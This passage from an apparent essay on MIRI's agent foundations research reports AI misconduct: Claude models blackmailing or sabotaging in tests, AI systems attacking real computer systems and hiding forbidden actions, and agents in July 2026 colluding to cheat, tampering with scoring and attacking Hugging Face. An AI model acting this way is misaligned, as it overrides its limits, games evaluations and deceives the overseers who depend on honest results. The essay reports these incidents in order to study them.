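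Christiano gave another argument that prediction could be dangerous, though he considered it only possibly correct. A predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a moment they choose. The argument also applies to deference, since an act-based agent has to predict what people would approve of. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to select our world from some range of possible worlds, and that a hypothesis which selects from the same range without the beings is simpler. AIXI gives a hypothesis that needs 20 extra bits about a million times less weight. The reply is strong if the beings add that much complexity, which is the point in dispute.

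The greater difficulty is that leading AI systems no longer only imitate. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all of today's most advanced language models are reinforcement-learning agents. Developers start with a network that predicts text, train it to earn rewards, and penalise it for straying too far from the original predictions. If the reward differs even rarely from what the designers want, its behaviour can be very bad. An agent that runs programs and sends messages also observes its actions changing things outside its computation, so it has strong reason to learn a model of the world that includes those effects. It can then act on whatever boundary its developers have set up.

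### Models that judge their own training data

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that experience with constitutional AI already counted against the programme. In this method, developers write principles in plain English, such as "be nice", and a language model judges whether possible training examples agree with them. The developers then train the model on the examples that pass. Turner saw this as a crude form of reflection, since the model is reasoning about training that will change how it thinks. He argued that if reflection were as hard and confusing as the programme implies, constitutional AI should have worked badly, but it worked well. He thought this mattered because future agents would probably use language models to judge their own plans.

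Turner thought that people who expect AI to look fine until disaster strikes should lose credibility relative to people whose sharper predictions about current systems come true. For example, if one view gave constitutional AI a 90 per cent chance of working and another gave it 50 per cent, its success should raise the odds in favour of the first view by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5).

One reply was that the theory concerns later, more capable systems, and that a person with a good theory of Go should not lose credit for failing to predict chess moves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly distinguished present from future AI. He described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

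The reply is fair to Demski and Garrabrant. They asked how an agent could have good reason to trust a successor more capable than itself, and constitutional AI works without an answer to that. They did not predict that a model would be unable to judge a paragraph against a written rule. But defenders who use this reply can no longer count the successes and failures of current AI as evidence for their own view. Turner's evidence does weaken the broader claim that developers can make no useful progress on alignment without a theory of reflection.

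Anthropic's later research partly supports him. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* now describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. At first, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

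A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. To make these, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its own answer to fit. This step mattered most, as the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent without it and about 1 per cent with it.

The same experiments show that self-evaluation can fail, and people still had to decide which model was fit to judge. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing examples with the preference model, a network that scores answers during training, but this worked even worse than the original 10,000 examples. They believed the preference model, like Claude at the time, had poor judgement about these situations. They also had Sonnet 4 write the advice because a larger model, Opus 4, was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

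Training on situations close to the test also improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models did in unfamiliar situations.

The problem has persisted as models have become more capable. Jack Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, studying what happens inside neural networks. In December 2026, he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He was also concerned that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to check whether a model's stated reasons are the ones it acted on.

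### The agents of July 2026

The most serious test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating agents on computer-security tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had shared advice on how to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. According to OpenAI, agents also changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code on 19 July, after the period that the METR investigation covered.

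These agents plainly took actions that their overseers would not approve of. This shows that training in 2026 did not reliably produce deference, even though deceiving people seldom seemed to be the agents' goal. Because the agents were trying to score well on a task, their behaviour does not show that a true act-based agent would fail.

The barriers meant to contain the agents also failed. These agents were not pure imitators, so their behaviour does not refute Cohen and Hutter's argument about pure imitators, but that argument gives little reassurance about the agents that companies now build. A model can also judge its own conduct well without that judgement controlling what it does. Some agents identified their actions as possible cheating, and identified a risk that the scoring system would fail them for cheating obviously, but continued anyway.

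So failures of the kind that worried MIRI do occur, but this does not settle whether agent foundations would have helped to prevent them. Demski and Garrabrant's example of an AI that seizes its own reward button describes well what the July agents were attempting. In the discussion of Dewey's post, a commenter replying on MIRI's behalf also listed AI systems that mislead their programmers among the failures they considered predictable. The commenter expected HRAD to help with many failures at once by improving people's general understanding, and did not match each open problem to a failure.

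But people can foresee this failure without the programme's mathematics, and foreseeing it did not prevent it. Demski and Garrabrant's remedy requires an agent that scores its imagined plans in a separate step, so that its designer can connect that step to the existing reward mechanism. Reinforcement learning doesn't create such a step in a network. It strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, which can include unnoticed tampering.

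Dewey predicted in 2017 that if a lack of basic theory left AI developers exposed to unknown dangers, some informative failures would probably appear early, and researchers would be able to recognise the need for HRAD. Such failures have appeared, but investigators are mostly not asking about basic theory. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the causes. Logical induction and UDT do not answer these questions. A theory of how training gives a network its goals might. Subsystem alignment is the part of the programme that requires one, but the 2018 sequence described that problem without solving it.

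## How the programme fared: outside reviews, MIRI's change of strategy and later work

Enough time has passed to compare the critics' forecasts with what happened. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, where Dewey worked, carried out an elaborate review of MIRI's research to help decide how much money to give MIRI.

### The 2016 review and the grants

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five, all on highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to see what an extra researcher might contribute and to avoid older papers that Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have helped write.

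Christiano and three other technical advisers (Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four papers, with two advisers reading each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, particularly how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisers and the funder's staff then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

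The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy described its low estimate of the agenda's potential as particularly tentative. It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

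The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflective reasoning. Its reviewer found it technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it.

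MIRI told the funder in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work. But almost nobody outside MIRI could then check that quality, which would make it hard for a funder to justify a grant. The prediction is also a weaker objection to the finding on relevance, because Dewey had many conversations with MIRI staff before he reached his view.

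Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mostly for reasons other than the papers. It doubted its own assessment because few people were clearly qualified to make one, and it credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem in detail when hardly anyone else was discussing it. It also hoped for better results from a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, that MIRI had announced that May. It did not expect to renew its support for more than two or three years unless the case for the research became stronger.

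Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more in total than the grant it had rejected. The main reason was logical induction, the fifth result in the 2016 review. Only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it then, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had since reviewed the result very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI.

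The renewal suggests that the first review had undervalued MIRI's output, and that a good enough result could impress an outsider. But it did little to resolve the doubt about relevance. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research because of its advisers' opinions and arguments, though it now saw a much more robust case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Half of the advisers' 20 years have now passed, and the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning.

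### MIRI changes course

By the time of the renewal, MIRI was already turning to other work. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations from 2013. Between 2017 and 2020, its main effort went into new research that involved much more engineering. Demski and Garrabrant published their sequence while MIRI, their employer, was putting most of its hope in this other research.

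In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He was not judging the problems in the 2018 sequence. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale over the next two years, but did not try to expand the team.

MIRI also kept much of its research private, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. Demski later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that highly secretive work had left him somewhat burned out. The idea had always been that something would happen if MIRI found a good enough result, but he was unsure what. He also believed that secrecy slowed the research significantly by cutting off feedback, although some people at MIRI disagreed.

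In the January 2024 update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had thought likely. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away.

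One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in the same document. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that would support regulation.

The agent foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024. Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. MIRI's leaders had first considered refocusing the team or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship.

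They do not seem to have concluded that the research was irrelevant. People inside MIRI told Demski he should carry on with roughly the same work. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

MIRI said it had become more pessimistic that technical alignment research could succeed in time unless policy first slowed AI down. But lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because MIRI was campaigning for a halt, and a halt is only useful if people use the extra years. One commenter asked at the time why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems that it thought somebody had to solve. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it.

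Slow progress therefore probably mattered as well. In the January update, MIRI admitted that alignment researchers, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was likely to be necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and that humanity should first find ways to make people smarter and leave alignment to those smarter people. That is a reason to think the problems are too hard for today's researchers, not that they are the wrong problems. MIRI's leaders came to doubt that anyone would find the theory in time, which was a different concern from that of most outside critics, who had doubted that it would apply to neural networks.

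### The comparison with string theory

The researchers who left MIRI had trouble finding money. A new group called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several of them but received relatively little. Demski set up a page where supporters could pay for his research directly.

In 2025 a critic argued online with Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, about the field's lack of experimental results. The critic compared the field to string theory, which studies the universe at scales that no experiment can reach, and thought that agent foundations researchers had likewise put themselves beyond testing by studying idealised superintelligent systems. The critic said they used people and existing AI mainly as material to fit their theories to, and made no testable predictions about present or near-future systems. The founders of computer science, the critic added, could at least expect to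 run experiments later.

Altair answered that he wanted to understand what agency is and to find a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, not a theory of idealised superintelligence. The critic replied that Altair had described the goal, while the complaint had been about the method. The critic added that they would like to see such predictions if the research had progressed far enough to produce them. Another reply was that most of the work of Garrabrant, Demski, Ngo and several others did not use the method the critic had complained about.

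The comparison with string theory is unfair in one respect. Nobody can build a machine to reach the energies that interest string theorists. If agent foundations is about all agents, though, researchers can test it on existing ones, including small neural networks that anyone can experiment on, which also makes the shortage of tests harder to excuse.

One participant did offer a prediction. They had expected a language model, without extra training, to do reasonably well at continuing sequences generated by randomly chosen computer programs, and apparently it did. Solomonoff induction is the ideal method for this task. The same person mentioned work by Peter Bloem in which a network first trained on a similar task became better at predicting ordinary text. They called the link to agent foundations very loose and said they were working on a better example.

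This goes further than anything Dewey had found in 2017, because somebody used an ideal theory to predict what a real network would do. But that theory was Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s and, like AIXI, treats the reasoner as outside its world. A comparable result for embedded agency would be a prediction that follows from the fact that a network is part of its environment, and that someone who treated the network as outside its environment would get wrong.

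### Ngo on the record of prosaic alignment

Agent foundations might still have been a good bet if the alternatives did worse. Ten years after Christiano made his proposal, Morgan S found in *Prosaic AI alignment* (November 2026) that it had become more or less the standard way of thinking in the field, even if people had forgotten the original arguments. Ngo had published a much harsher history that August.

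In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that prosaic alignment turned into research that mostly made AI more capable. Around 2018 its supporters had three similar plans for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. One was Christiano's, Geoffrey Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other, and Jan Leike proposed having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. All three researchers then worked on training models on human ratings, which they saw as a first step.

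Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. The first step made language models far more useful. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained on ratings to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many weights. ChatGPT used the same kind of training, and its success brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano disputes the importance of this training, and believes ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations.

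Ngo attributes part of the trouble to an assumption shared by Christiano and MIRI that understanding intelligence is valuable mainly for building an aligned AI from scratch. Once it looked likely that companies would build AI with deep learning, that understanding seemed to have little use. Neither Christiano nor MIRI took into account its use in aligning other people's neural networks, which now interests Ngo.

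Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, does not exempt himself from the criticism. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he objects that people who set out to favour safety over capability achieved the opposite, and that others in the field were too reluctant to say so.

Several people had already questioned the contrast in response to an earlier instalment. One asked why better theories of agency would not speed up AI too. Ngo thought that conceptual work helped alignment much more than capabilities, but admitted that his argument had a deep gap here. Another reader thought that Anthropic had produced some high-quality alignment research, and that agent foundations had not produced much.

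Wei Dai objected that MIRI's strategy had been no wiser. Around 2013 its stated plan was to have a small team build a self-improving AI, and Dai believed that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan by then. Dai cited the earlier statements, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former MIRI researcher had told him. Ngo also argued that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully" because its first step was to solve agent foundations, so when MIRI got stuck, it had not put money and computing power into a system that nobody understood.

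That advantage is a reason to think the programme did little harm, not that it did much good. If Ngo's history is accurate, prosaic research had a large and unwelcome side effect, but it could still have made models behave better. Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice, for instance, greatly reduced misbehaviour in one of its models, at least on the test they used.

### The new team at Resolution

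In 2026 Resolution, an alignment organisation first called Sequent, became a new home for agent foundations research. It brought together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the geometry of a network's errors affects what it learns. Geoffrey Irving is one of the founders. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate much of its research. It expects theory to help with the automation, because a proof is a far better guide than an experiment to which lines of automated research are worth following.

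Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote the 2018 sequence, now work on Resolution's agent foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the other members as Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and himself, and plans to recruit more. He writes that reading *Embedded Agency* is the best way to understand most of the team's motivation. The team's current projects include work on what concepts are and on better foundations for game theory.

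A third project, on trust and legitimacy, is close to what Demski called his main research programme when he left MIRI. He wanted to know when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as safety. To avoid harmful changes, the agent must be able to trust its later versions, so he was looking for the conditions under which one intelligence can trust another. People might use the same conditions to judge when they are justified in trusting an AI. This is the robust delegation problem from the 2018 sequence, which is still open eight years later.

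Funding is no longer as scarce. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution reported a firm commitment of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and need for computing power. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, once hesitated to give MIRI more than $500,000. It now pays for Demski and Garrabrant's work, but the grant supports all of Resolution's research, so it does not necessarily mean that the funder has changed its mind about agent foundations.

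Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety research, is "unlikely to be very useful" if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying such AI. MIRI had reached much the same view when it let the team go. Unlike MIRI, he thinks it is worthwhile to "continue chipping away" at the problems in the meantime, partly because he finds them interesting.

He also hopes that AI will speed up the research, but does not know by how much. Before joining, he worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable in general, though his best guess is that it will only make good use of existing AI. Ngo has become more worried about this, because a machine that can do alignment research is so similar to one that can do other AI research. Resolution had offered Ngo a job in agent foundations, then withdrew the offer out of concern that his public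 political opinions would make hiring harder. He still respected its leaders for taking seriously the idea that there are deep theories of intelligence still to be discovered.

Resolution has already automated some mathematics, though none on embedded agency. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that one of Resolution's researchers used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem that singular learning theory relies on. The agents took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and wrote about 600,000 lines. They worked from a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Nobody could yet write such a plan for the five-and-ten problem, because someone must work out what "if I took the $10" should mean before there is anything to prove.
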